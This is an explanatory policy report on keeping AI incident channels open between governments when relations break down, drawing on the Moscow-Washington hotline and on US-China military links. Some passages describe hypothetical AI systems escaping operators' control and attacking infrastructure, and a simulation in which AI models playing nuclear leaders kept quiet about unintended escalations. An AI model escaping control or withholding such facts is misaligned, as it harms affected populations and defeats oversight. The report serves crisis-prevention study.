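# Keeping AI incident communication channels open when diplomatic relations break down

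## What an incident channel is and how a rupture breaks it

An AI incident channel is a standing arrangement through which governments and AI companies warn one another about a dangerous failure of an AI system. The idea comes from the hotlines that nuclear-armed states built during the Cold War and from the rules under which states tell each other about reactor accidents. It has only recently become a practical political issue. RAND (2026), an American policy research organisation, warned that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. Incidents that year included a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the United States and China agreed to establish an incident channel, as the news site ChinaTechNews reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

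An incident is hardest to handle when the governments concerned are not speaking. Suppose an AI system from a company in one country escapes its operators' control and starts damaging power or water networks in another. The company may know within an hour that the cause is a malfunction, but the affected country sees only the damage, which can look the same whether it comes from an accident or an attack.

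*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a role-playing exercise on a version of this problem, run four times at RAND. Fifty people, seventeen of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers after a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know who was behind it. If it was China, players said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should move to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The first and third responses conflict, because a government cannot mobilise against a country while asking for its deep cooperation. The players did find some steps worth taking whoever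 was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres, and all four groups said that a back channel to China, prepared in advance, would help.

The designers had decided beforehand that the culprit would be a rogue AI, so the exercises are no guide to how likely such an event is. They are better evidence of how much misattribution matters, which means taking an accident for a deliberate attack or blaming the wrong party. Misattribution appeared more clearly in a computer experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The simulation sometimes made a player's move more escalatory than the player intended, and told only that player. These accidents happened in 18 of 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended, although the prompts raised the option, and the models read their opponents' accidents as aggression.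 This is weak evidence about human leaders, but it illustrates how a party can have the facts and a way to send them and still keep quiet.

### What counts as an AI incident

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* defines an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and which endangers life or property seriously enough to call for an urgent, large-scale response. The paper, by Karson and Koh, was published in July 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its examples are a malfunctioning autonomous system, the theft and spread of a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a compromised system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries.

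The words "discrete" and "urgent" exclude slow problems, such as a gradual loss of performance or a model's drift away from the conditions of its training, which need steady repair rather than an emergency call. techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024) summarises a broader definition proposed by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. That definition covers harmful events from the development, use or malfunction of AI systems, whether or not they are urgent. Its breadth suits a database, but would bring too many reports to a line that somebody has to answer at once.

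If slow harms are left out, though, nobody hears about them, and including them is difficult. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of escalation criteria on ten incidents and found that the criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events with an identifiable AI cause. They worked badly for what the researchers call standing conditions, such as psychological harm spread thinly over hundreds of thousands of chatbot users. Such harm has no beginning and no border, so counting it as an incident would mean a permanent alert. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate or severity of the harm, so a slow problem could become an incident when it suddenly worsens.

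### Sharing, notification and joint response

People often use "incident channel" for several different activities, and a rupture affects some more than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models), distinguishes three in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings and threats before anything has gone wrong, and it depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting is a one-way message to an authority after a specific event. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it.

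Karson and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" for messages between states, because reporting suggests a duty to a regulator and their proposed channel is voluntary. A notification is a short factual message that an incident has happened, with no promise to explain or negotiate. An acknowledgement confirms receipt and commits the receiver to nothing. These two messages are about the least that hostile governments can exchange and still be in contact. A government that has cut off talks in protest could plausibly accept a notification without dropping the protest. Joint response requires far more, since each side would have to act on the other's information.

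A notification can be brief and still be useful. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies quickly tell their government about the events leading up to an incident, its effects and their response so far, with containment as a separate step. The proposal is partly modeled on nuclear regulation. American nuclear power plants must notify the regulator within 1 to 24 hours of discovering an incident, depending on its severity, and keep reporting as it unfolds. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis of the cause lead to premature and unreliable reports.

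The victim most wants to know the cause, which the sender is least able to establish in the first hour. Karson and Koh would keep attribution off the channel altogether, which makes sense as a way to avoid quarrels. But a government that writes "a system of ours is malfunctioning" has already partly answered the question of blame, so the boundary will be hard to maintain. Some of what remains unanswered can wait for later consultation. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren's September 2026 IAPS proposal, lists a review after the incident as a separate function, alongside shared definitions, routine information sharing and notification procedures.

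### The five parts of a channel

A channel consists of named contacts, a link, a message format, authority to send and answer, and legal permission to do so. The best-known kind is the hotline, a direct link kept ready for urgent messages between leaders, ministries or armed forces. Armed forces that operate near each other may also keep a deconfliction line to avoid accidental clashes. The link, which people tend to picture as a red telephone, can work perfectly while any of the other four parts fails.

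Contacts fail when people change jobs and nobody replaces their names on the list. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points to the turnover of leading American officials every four years. Contacts can also lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means. Karson and Koh complain that existing lines between Washington and Beijing have this problem, so even a prompt and friendly call might not help the receiver understand the incident.

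Links can fail for technical reasons, and an AI incident may cause the failure. Players in one of the RAND exercises pointed out that a rogue AI spreading through the world's networks would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, and asked for a trusted alternative. The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) notes that some nuclear-armed states may have no direct line to their adversaries at all.

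An incident channel needs an agreed message template and agreed terms. Without them, a duty officer has to work out, perhaps through a translator, whether "loss of control" means a crashed server or an AI system acting on its own. Karson and Koh suggest building the template from existing schemes, including the OECD's common reporting framework and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases.

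The authority to speak for the state varies with the level of the line. Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes a trade-off on the Chinese side. A call between presidents skips the intermediaries but carries heavy political meaning. The ministerial line reached a defence minister, Dong Jun, who did not sit on the Central Military Commission and had no real power to decide. Lines between naval or coast guard services reach people who know what is happening at sea, but a dual chain of command slows them down.

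An incident channel needs legal permission, or a lab's lawyers may stop a warning from being sent. The lab may fear that a warning will expose it to penalties, lawsuits or rivals, and the law may be unclear on what it can share. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange safety information, and the Forum had to build legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law before they could do so candidly. Its sharing pilot covered six American or American-owned companies. A lab that wanted to warn a ministry in a rival state would need considerably more legal protection.

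Even with all five parts in order, the other side can decline to answer. Ruhl (2024) writes in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that establishing a hotline is not enough, since both parties have to use it. Regular messages and tests in quiet times are the usual remedy for decay in the first three parts, but it is much less certain that they also make a government more willing to answer in a crisis. Governments classify most crisis communications, and *Call me, maybe?*, a report from the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, found little empirical evidence that hotlines work, despite a clear theory of why they should.

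### Degrees of rupture

A rupture is a period in which one or both governments suspend, refuse or abandon official contact. Ruptures range in severity from an unreturned call to open war, and each level of severity damages different parts of a channel first.

| Degree | What happens | What it damages first |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered call | One side sends a message and the other does not reply, while other contact may go on | Authority: nobody has leave to answer |
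| Suspended talks | A government cancels or postpones meetings, often in protest | Contacts: counterparts no longer meet |
| Lapse through neglect | Nobody ends the channel, but meetings and tests stop | Contacts and link: names go out of date and equipment goes untested |
| Sanctions | A government forbids dealings with certain companies, agencies or people | Legal permission |
| Broken relations | Governments withdraw their diplomats and close embassies | Contacts, and the ordinary route for messages |
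| War | Armed forces fight | Potentially every part, though the two sides may keep a deconfliction line |

The ruptures in the table's rows do not have to happen in order. A government can sanction a lab while presidents are exchanging visits, and for the lab's engineers that may be a more complete rupture than a diplomatic quarrel. A channel can also lapse through neglect, without any quarrel. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, observed that China and the United States had last held an official AI dialogue in May 2024, more than two years earlier.

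An unanswered call is the mildest degree of rupture and the most ambiguous. The caller cannot tell whether the link is dead, the official is absent, or the silence is a deliberate snub, and may assume the worst. The two sides may also disagree about whether silence is rude. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, American officials may have learned from the Soviet hotline to expect a swift reply to any hotline message, an expectation that Beijing evidently does not share. An automatic acknowledgement would at least confirm that the message had arrived.

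When two governments lose direct contact, a third-party host can sometimes carry messages through a channel it runs between them. The host may be an international body, a neutral state or a private organisation. It can supply contacts and a link, but each government still has to authorise someone to use them.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by how official they are. Track I talks are between governments. Track II brings together people outside government who have access to it, typically academics, think-tank experts and former officials. Track 1.5 includes both groups, with the serving officials taking part in a private capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* and the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) both recommend the unofficial tracks when official relations are strained or broken. USIP sees Track 1.5 as a way for policymakers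 to keep exchanging views privately after Track I collapses.

Track II participants can exchange views, but they are less suited to raising an alarm. Although they have contacts abroad, often excellent ones, and usually some means of reaching them, they have no authority to speak for their governments. An article in Canadian Government Executive argues that their work should not even be called diplomacy, because they do not represent the state and should not try to. A professor can pass on a warning but cannot acknowledge one on a government's behalf. Track II is also slow. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes a Track II series on AI and national security with Tsinghua University, whose teams met in neutral countries over five years. Meetings like these can settle what a message should contain and get the result to officials through the confidential briefings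 and memos that USIP calls transfer mechanisms.

### What is different about AI

Older channels mostly link states that own the dangerous equipment, but with frontier AI, companies own the equipment and hold the information about it. In the simulated crisis described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France depended on what the developer chose to share. A review of thirty companies in American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) found that 60 per cent of the American firms and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks from their products. A government therefore needs to hear from the lab before it can inform another government, and that first message can fail even when diplomatic relations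 are good.

The lab does not have all the facts either. Gomez and colleagues describe incidents in which the developer sees the trigger, such as the theft of a model's weights, but not the harm, because it happens in other people's systems. In a cross-border incident, the cause may be visible on one side of the rupture and the damage on the other. If the model's weights are already public, there may be no company that can see the cause.

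Ruhl imagines a lab's system in a third country that begins to gather resources on stock markets and probe critical infrastructure, leaving China and the United States perhaps minutes to act together. But the defence telephone line between the two countries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Karson and Koh.

An explanation may not persuade anyone even if it arrives in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI models fail in ways that resist simple explanation. A state whose weapon has misfired because of its AI may be unable to explain convincingly what happened or guarantee that it will not happen again. If the cause were a stuck valve or a lost pilot, the state would at least have some evidence to show.

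Governments also lack common categories for what they would report. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, compares California's duty to report "critical safety incidents" with New York's window of about 72 hours and China's requirements for rapid reporting. It finds that all three share the principle that companies must not hide serious failures, but a standard definition has only been proposed. Without thresholds, even a single government loses time. In the exercises by Shamir and colleagues, European officials spent part of the crisis debating whether it qualified as a crisis.

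The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 also mostly require no report until harm has occurred, Gomez and colleagues found. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights becomes reportable only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. A lab could discover such a theft, see no harm yet, and owe its own government no report under that law, so the government would have nothing to pass on.

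## Washington and Moscow: the hotline and the risk reduction centres, 1963 to 2026

Since 1963, Washington and Moscow have set up a written hotline between their leaders, signed agreements that oblige each side to report certain accidents, and opened a pair of offices that exchange messages around the clock. Their armed forces later added telephone lines for Syria and Ukraine. The basic links have survived every rupture in relations so far, but each side is now willing to send much less over them, with the sharpest decline since 2023.

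### A written line between leaders

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a hotline to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, proposed it to American officials. Negotiations stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 showed how slow communication between the two leaders was. The Soviet ambassador sent his cables from Washington by commercial telegram, and Ruhl quotes him recalling that he prayed the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and the hotline opened on 30 August.

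Each end of the hotline had translators and teletype machines, which print text typed at the other end. The Americans had first proposed a voice line, but the planners came to fear that leaders talking live might lose their tempers, phrase something badly or be mistranslated. A written message gave the receiver time to read it, consult and draft a reply. VOA reports that the first American test message was the typing exercise about the quick brown fox, and that the Soviets answered with a description of a sunset. Operators have tested the link every hour since. According to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*, a linguist who helped to run the first machine recalled that the first real news it carried was President Kennedy's assassination.

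Simon and Simon count 11 known Cold War episodes in which either side used the hotline. Leaders used it during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and President Carter used it to object to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, say it was used "dozens of times", perhaps because they count differently. They also quote Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, who in 1983 called the link "invaluable in major crises". Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, because only the 1967 messages are readily available to scholars.

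### Six days in June 1967

Neither government used the hotline while the 1967 Middle East crisis built up. From 12 May the Soviet Union passed Egypt false reports of Israeli troops massing near Syria, Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israel, and war became likely. On 28 May President Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, appealed to Moscow through ordinary channels to act with them, and got no answer.

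Israel attacked on 5 June. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first message at 7:47 a.m. Washington time. According to the website The Liberty Incident, the American terminal turned out to be in the Pentagon, so the defence secretary had the line extended to the White House. The LBJ Presidential Library's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* puts Johnson's reply at 8:57, seventy minutes later.

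Johnson and Kosygin exchanged 19 messages by 10 June, none longer than 500 words. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* gives the total as 20 because it includes a telegram from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister that the Americans sent again over the hotline.

The messages served very different purposes. Kosygin's first was vague and could have gone through an embassy just as well. Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leadership had drafted it before the war to buy time for its Arab allies. It mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours, and Kosygin had earlier asked how the hotline machine worked because he might soon need it. This evidence is circumstantial, and the Soviet records that might settle the question may not exist.

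Johnson's answer reached Moscow over the hotline at 6:43 p.m. on 6 June, when the two countries' ambassadors at the United Nations had already been negotiating for 45 minutes. The Soviet mission in New York was so far behind the hotline exchange that a deputy foreign minister telephoned it on an open line to say that new instructions were coming. That night Kosygin used the hotline to tell Johnson about a ceasefire agreement he already knew of.

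Johnson had also complained that Soviet media were accusing American aircraft of joining the Israeli attack. Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, learned that the charge was false, and had its media drop it. But Moscow never told Johnson that his complaint had succeeded, so the Americans kept working to rebut the charge.

The exchange of 8 June comes closest to an incident notification. Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and Johnson sent aircraft towards it. He started the hotline exchange himself, for the only time in the war, to keep Moscow from misreading the flights. Kosygin passed the information on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

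Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to warn that the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military", unless Israel stopped fighting. The two sides exchanged six messages in just over three hours. The Americans made no threat in return and replied that Israel was about to stop, which it did. A Soviet intelligence officer had orders to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but the lunch took place too late to affect the outcome.

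Simon and Simon only partly accept Johnson's claim that the hotline eased the crisis, and consider the hotline a poor tool for negotiation. The war tested the link's speed more than its ability to survive a break in diplomatic relations, because the American and Soviet embassies stayed open throughout.

### Duties to report an accident

The 1963 agreement provided a link but left it to each leader to decide what deserved a message. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971 began to fill that gap. According to the text in the US State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, each government must notify the other immediately of:

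- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon;
- unidentified objects on its missile warning systems;
- signs of interference with those systems or their communications.

The duty to report an event applies only if it could create a risk of nuclear war, which leaves a lot to the judgement of the government that would have to report it. Each government must also announce in advance any missile launch that will pass beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The owner of a weapon involved in an accident must try to disarm or destroy it. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each government promises to act in ways that reduce the chance of the other misreading its actions, and each "may" inform the other or ask for information. The governments send urgent messages mainly by hotline.

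The agreement requires each government to report what its sensors detect as well as what its own weapons do, so the duty can fall on whichever side notices the problem. The notice need not explain the cause. Both features matter for any later incident channel. The agreement has no end date.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 dealt with a more common danger. American and Soviet warships and aircraft shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided. The agreement required them to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres, refrain from simulated attacks and give notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. Naval attachés, the navies' representatives in the two embassies, passed on information about collisions and other incidents, and the navies met every year to go over complaints. Officers who understood the events could therefore discuss them regularly, well below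 the level at which governments usually stage protests.

### The risk reduction centres

In 1983 a working group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed joint centres that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and host talks on doctrine. The Soviet Union insisted on a narrower role. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the agreement of 15 September 1987 produced two offices that mainly pass along notifications required by other treaties. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence.

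The American centre runs three eight-hour shifts a day, according to the US State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, and the treaty requires a Russian speaker on each. Staff follow written procedures for each type of message. TIME magazine described two back-up sites and links to Moscow by both satellite and undersea cable. Staff at the two centres exchange a test message every two hours.

Most messages are routine, and a typical one records that a missile or launcher has changed status or location. In its first year the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow. By 2023 it served 13 agreements and more than 50 foreign partners, and had also begun to carry notices of cyber incidents. An improvised warning would probably count as a service or miscellaneous message, and the centre logged only 2 to 27 of those a year with all its partners between 2017 and 2022.

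Unlike the hotline, the routine lets a watch officer send a message without first finding a minister. Gottemoeller, who negotiated the last US-Russian arms treaty, and Zhukov point out that the governments have in effect authorised these messages in advance.

The best-known improvised message went out on 11 September 2001. The attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military link to Moscow just as the United States was raising its forces' alert level. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, reported the change through the centre, adding, "This is not directed at Russia".

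Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they would launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the officers who ran Russia's early warning system, and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a message sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. That is plausible because the centre belongs to the defence ministry, but it can't be tested. Relations had not broken down in either case, and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush after the 11 September attacks.

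### From Afghanistan to Crimea

The serious ruptures began with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Neither Washington nor Moscow cut the hotline, and in 1984, with relations still very bad, they agreed to add equipment for sending images. Their navies also continued to meet every year.

The lines were of little use in the most dangerous months. In September 1983 Soviet warning systems mistakenly showed five incoming American missiles, and one officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate. The 1971 agreement arguably required Moscow to notify Washington, but there is no public sign that it did, and the episode became known only in the 1990s. That November the Soviet Union raised its combat readiness because it misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a real strike. Washington could have sent a reassurance over the hotline, but American leaders did not know how frightened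 the Kremlin was, and their intelligence agencies worked it out fully only in 1990.

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States halted joint exercises, meetings and port visits with the Russian armed forces, but the two countries kept exchanging treaty messages. In 2017, the American risk reduction centre received 1,035 notifications from Russia under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and sent 1,172. Each country's inspectors kept visiting the other's bases until the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020.

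### Syria and Ukraine: lines between commanders

In October 2015, with American and Russian aircraft bombing in Syria, the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety. It set up a deconfliction line between an American operations centre in Qatar and Russian officers in Syria. After a chemical attack, the United States warned the Russians over that line before firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base on 7 April 2017. Russia announced within hours that it was suspending the memorandum.

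It is unclear exactly what stopped. The Russian defence ministry said it would close the line at midnight, while American officials said they were still in contact. In May the two countries' top generals agreed to return to the memorandum in full. Russia declared a second suspension in June, after an American fighter shot down a Syrian aircraft, but General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the operations centres had spoken that same morning. Most of the evidence that the calls continued is American. Still, both announcements look more like public protests than real disconnections, which makes sense because Russian pilots needed the line as much as American ones did.

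An open line did not guarantee an honest answer. In February 2018 American officers called their Russian counterparts as a column approached an American position in eastern Syria. The Russians said the attackers were not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then struck the column, which included Russian mercenaries.

The United States and Russia set up a new deconfliction line on 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, with the American end at the headquarters of US European Command in Stuttgart. By late November, American officials had acknowledged using it once, apart from tests, to express concern about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine.

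Reaching senior commanders was harder. On 15 November 2022 a missile killed two people in a Polish village, and early reports blamed Russia, which raised the prospect of an attack on a NATO member. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the next day that his staff had tried to connect him with his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, and failed. The allies soon concluded from their own tracking data that the missile was probably a stray from Ukrainian air defences. Milley and Gerasimov did speak in March 2023, within a day or so of a Russian fighter colliding with an American drone over the Black Sea. Even with a line in Stuttgart, access to commanders seems to have depended on whether they were willing to talk at the time.

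### What stopped with New START

The risk reduction centres at first kept exchanging messages during the war in Ukraine. Russia sent 891 New START notifications in 2022 and the United States sent 1,182, each more than in 2021, when Russia sent 677. By volume, the pandemic years disrupted this traffic more than the first year of the war did.

The other parts of New START were already failing. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) reports that Russia exempted all its sites from inspection in August 2022 and put off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission in November, and that Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February 2023. By the start of that month the two sides had exchanged 25,449 notifications under the treaty. Russia promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits and to keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches.

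The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists the stages of the American response. The United States kept sending daily notifications alone for about three months, hoping to bring Russia back, and then stopped.

| Exchange | Legal basis | After the 2023 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Status and location of missiles and launchers | New START | Russia stopped on 28 February, the United States on 1 June |
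| Full force data, twice a year | New START | Neither side sent the March 2023 update |
| On-site inspections | New START | None since the pause of March 2020 |
| Launches of long-range and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 1988 agreement | Both sides undertook to continue |
| Major strategic exercises | 1989 agreement | The United States continued |
| Line tests and service messages | 1987 agreement on the centres | Both sides continued |

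Officials told TIME that Russian notifications would probably fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. Yet a State Department official said that day-to-day contact between the centres had not decreased. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, confirmed in May 2023 that both sides were still testing their channels.

The purpose of each notice helps explain which ones stopped and which continued. Most New START notices helped the receiver check that the sender was obeying the treaty, so withholding them was a way to punish the other side. Moscow made resuming them conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine, and Washington withheld its own to preserve reciprocity. A launch notice also protects the sender, because the other side might otherwise mistake a test for an attack, so neither government gains much by cancelling launch notices.

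New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Trump declined a Russian offer to respect the treaty's central limits for another year. Accepting would probably not have brought the notices back, since Russia had proposed to keep the limits without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The presidents of the United States, Russia and China have still held their first formal three-way summit since the treaty lapsed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

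The hotline, the 1971 duties, the centres and the 1988 launch agreement all predate New START and do not depend on it. It is less certain whether the two countries still exchange launch notices. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (Gamberini, 2024) describes the American centre exchanging them in December 2024. After New START expired, a Russian commentator told TASS that the two countries should at least keep exchanging the notices, which suggests that he did not take their survival for granted. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on states to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches, and the Russian foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as untenable, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Moscow could reject that general appeal and still send the bilateral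 notices.

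## Washington and Beijing: military lines that go unanswered, 1998 to 2026

The United States and China have channels much like those between Washington and Moscow: a telephone link between presidents, another between defence ministries, and regular meetings between officers. The equipment seems to have worked throughout, but in most serious crises since 1999 Chinese officials have refused American calls or left them waiting. Beijing has also often broken off the meetings.

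### The lines and their rules

Washington and Beijing built their military lines in stages:

- In January 1998 they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), under which officers meet to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft.
- In April 1998 they announced a secure telephone link between the two presidents.
- In 2008 they agreed on the Defense Telephone Link between the two defence ministries, and added video in 2015.
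- In 2014 they signed memoranda on announcing major military activities and on how their forces should behave when they meet.
- In 2020 they set up a working group on crisis communication.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement provides a forum but no telephone line. Its meetings resemble the yearly ones between the American and Soviet navies, except that they began without rules on manoeuvring, which followed only in 2014. Each side uses them to raise its own complaints. In Shanghai in April 2025, the talks dealt with what the Americans called unsafe and unprofessional Chinese conduct at sea and in the air, according to The Watch, an American military magazine. In Hawaii that November, the Chinese side criticised American patrols in the Taiwan Strait and South China Sea, Particle.news reported.

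The Defense Telephone Link took five years to negotiate. Washington proposed it in 2003, and SpaceWar described it as China's first direct military telephone link with another country. During the negotiations, a Chinese submarine surfaced within five miles of the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* in October 2006, and China destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in January 2007. President Bush raised the matter with President Hu Jintao that September, and American officials announced the agreement on 29 February 2008, as Patterson reported in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008) records the first test that April, a brief call in which the American defence secretary congratulated his counterpart on his promotion. Hudson Institute's *A Military Hotline Would Mean Little* had predicted that a hotline would do little about differences in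 how the two defence establishments respond to emergencies.

The 48 hours' notice that Karson and Koh object to applies only to calls outside a crisis. In an annex published by the USC US-China Institute, the two defence ministries agreed that either side may ask for a call without notice in a crisis. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and if the requested officer is unavailable, it can propose someone else, including someone of lower rank. Ideally the call takes place within 48 hours of the request. If the secure link is down, the two sides should consider using ordinary telephones.

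Even the crisis rules are slow for an AI incident. They also let a ministry decline a call without breaking a commitment, since the written reply may be negative and the whole mechanism is voluntary. Because the link carries conversations, an American officer can deliver very little until a Chinese officer agrees to talk, whereas text sent over the Moscow hotline arrives whether or not the receiver wants to discuss it. The written request for a call includes the reason for it, so it could in principle carry a one-line warning, though the annex makes no provision for that.

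The two ministries were also supposed to review all proposed calls annually at their Defense Policy Coordination Talks. Beijing cancelled those talks in August 2022, so the review lapsed at a time when there were failed calls to discuss.

### From Belgrade to the balloon

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and killed three Chinese journalists. President Clinton tried to telephone the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin. Freeman and McFarland write that Jiang refused the call for several days and suspended military contacts. An AI incident channel is meant for a situation much like this one, in which the side that caused the accident wanted to explain it and the victim would not listen.

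On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China detained them for 11 days. Karson and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after both the 1999 bombing and the 2001 collision. Freeman and McFarland write that in 2001 the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador in Beijing. Both statements could be true, since an embassy's call to a ministry does not use the presidential link. Freeman and McFarland's account is better because it identifies the caller, the receiver and the delay, while Karson and Koh do not say who placed the hotline call or when. The evidence that Beijing ignored a presidential call in 2001 is therefore weak. For 1999, "refused for several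 days" is also more accurate than "unanswered".

The Defense Telephone Link worked well at first. After the Sichuan earthquake of May 2008, Admiral Timothy Keating, the American commander in the Pacific, used it to offer China help. Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, credited the call with letting Washington offer aid and Beijing accept it, according to DVIDS's *Mullen Cites Value of Hotline, Military Contacts With China*.

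In December 2016 a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The Chinese crew acknowledged the American radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them. Neither side seems to have used the Defense Telephone Link. China returned the drone within a week.

The clearest success came in the autumn of 2020. Chinese leaders feared that President Trump would start a military crisis before the November election, and unofficial contacts, including retired officers, helped alert the Pentagon to this fear. General Milley then used the military link to assure his Chinese counterpart that no such crisis was coming.

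Two years later neither Milley nor the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, could reach anyone. Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022, and on 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. It "cancelled" three sets of military talks and "suspended" five kinds of civilian cooperation.

| Exchange | Beijing's announcement, August 2022 | Return |
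|---|---|---|
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | January 2024, at the Pentagon |
| MMCA meetings | Cancelled | April 2024, in Hawaii |
| Talks between theatre commanders | Cancelled | September 2024, by video |
| Climate talks | Suspended | After the presidents met in November 2022 |
| Action against illegal drugs | Suspended | After the presidents met in November 2023 |
| Repatriation of migrants, legal assistance, action against cross-border crime | Suspended | Repatriation and work against fraud were under way by November 2026 |
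| Defense Telephone Link | No announcement | Senior officers spoke again in December 2023 |

The military talks that Beijing had "cancelled" resumed between 17 and 25 months later, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore them. *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) describes the January 2024 meeting as the first in the series that carried out that decision. The difference in wording may have shown Washington how angry Beijing was, but it did not predict how long each exchange would stay closed.

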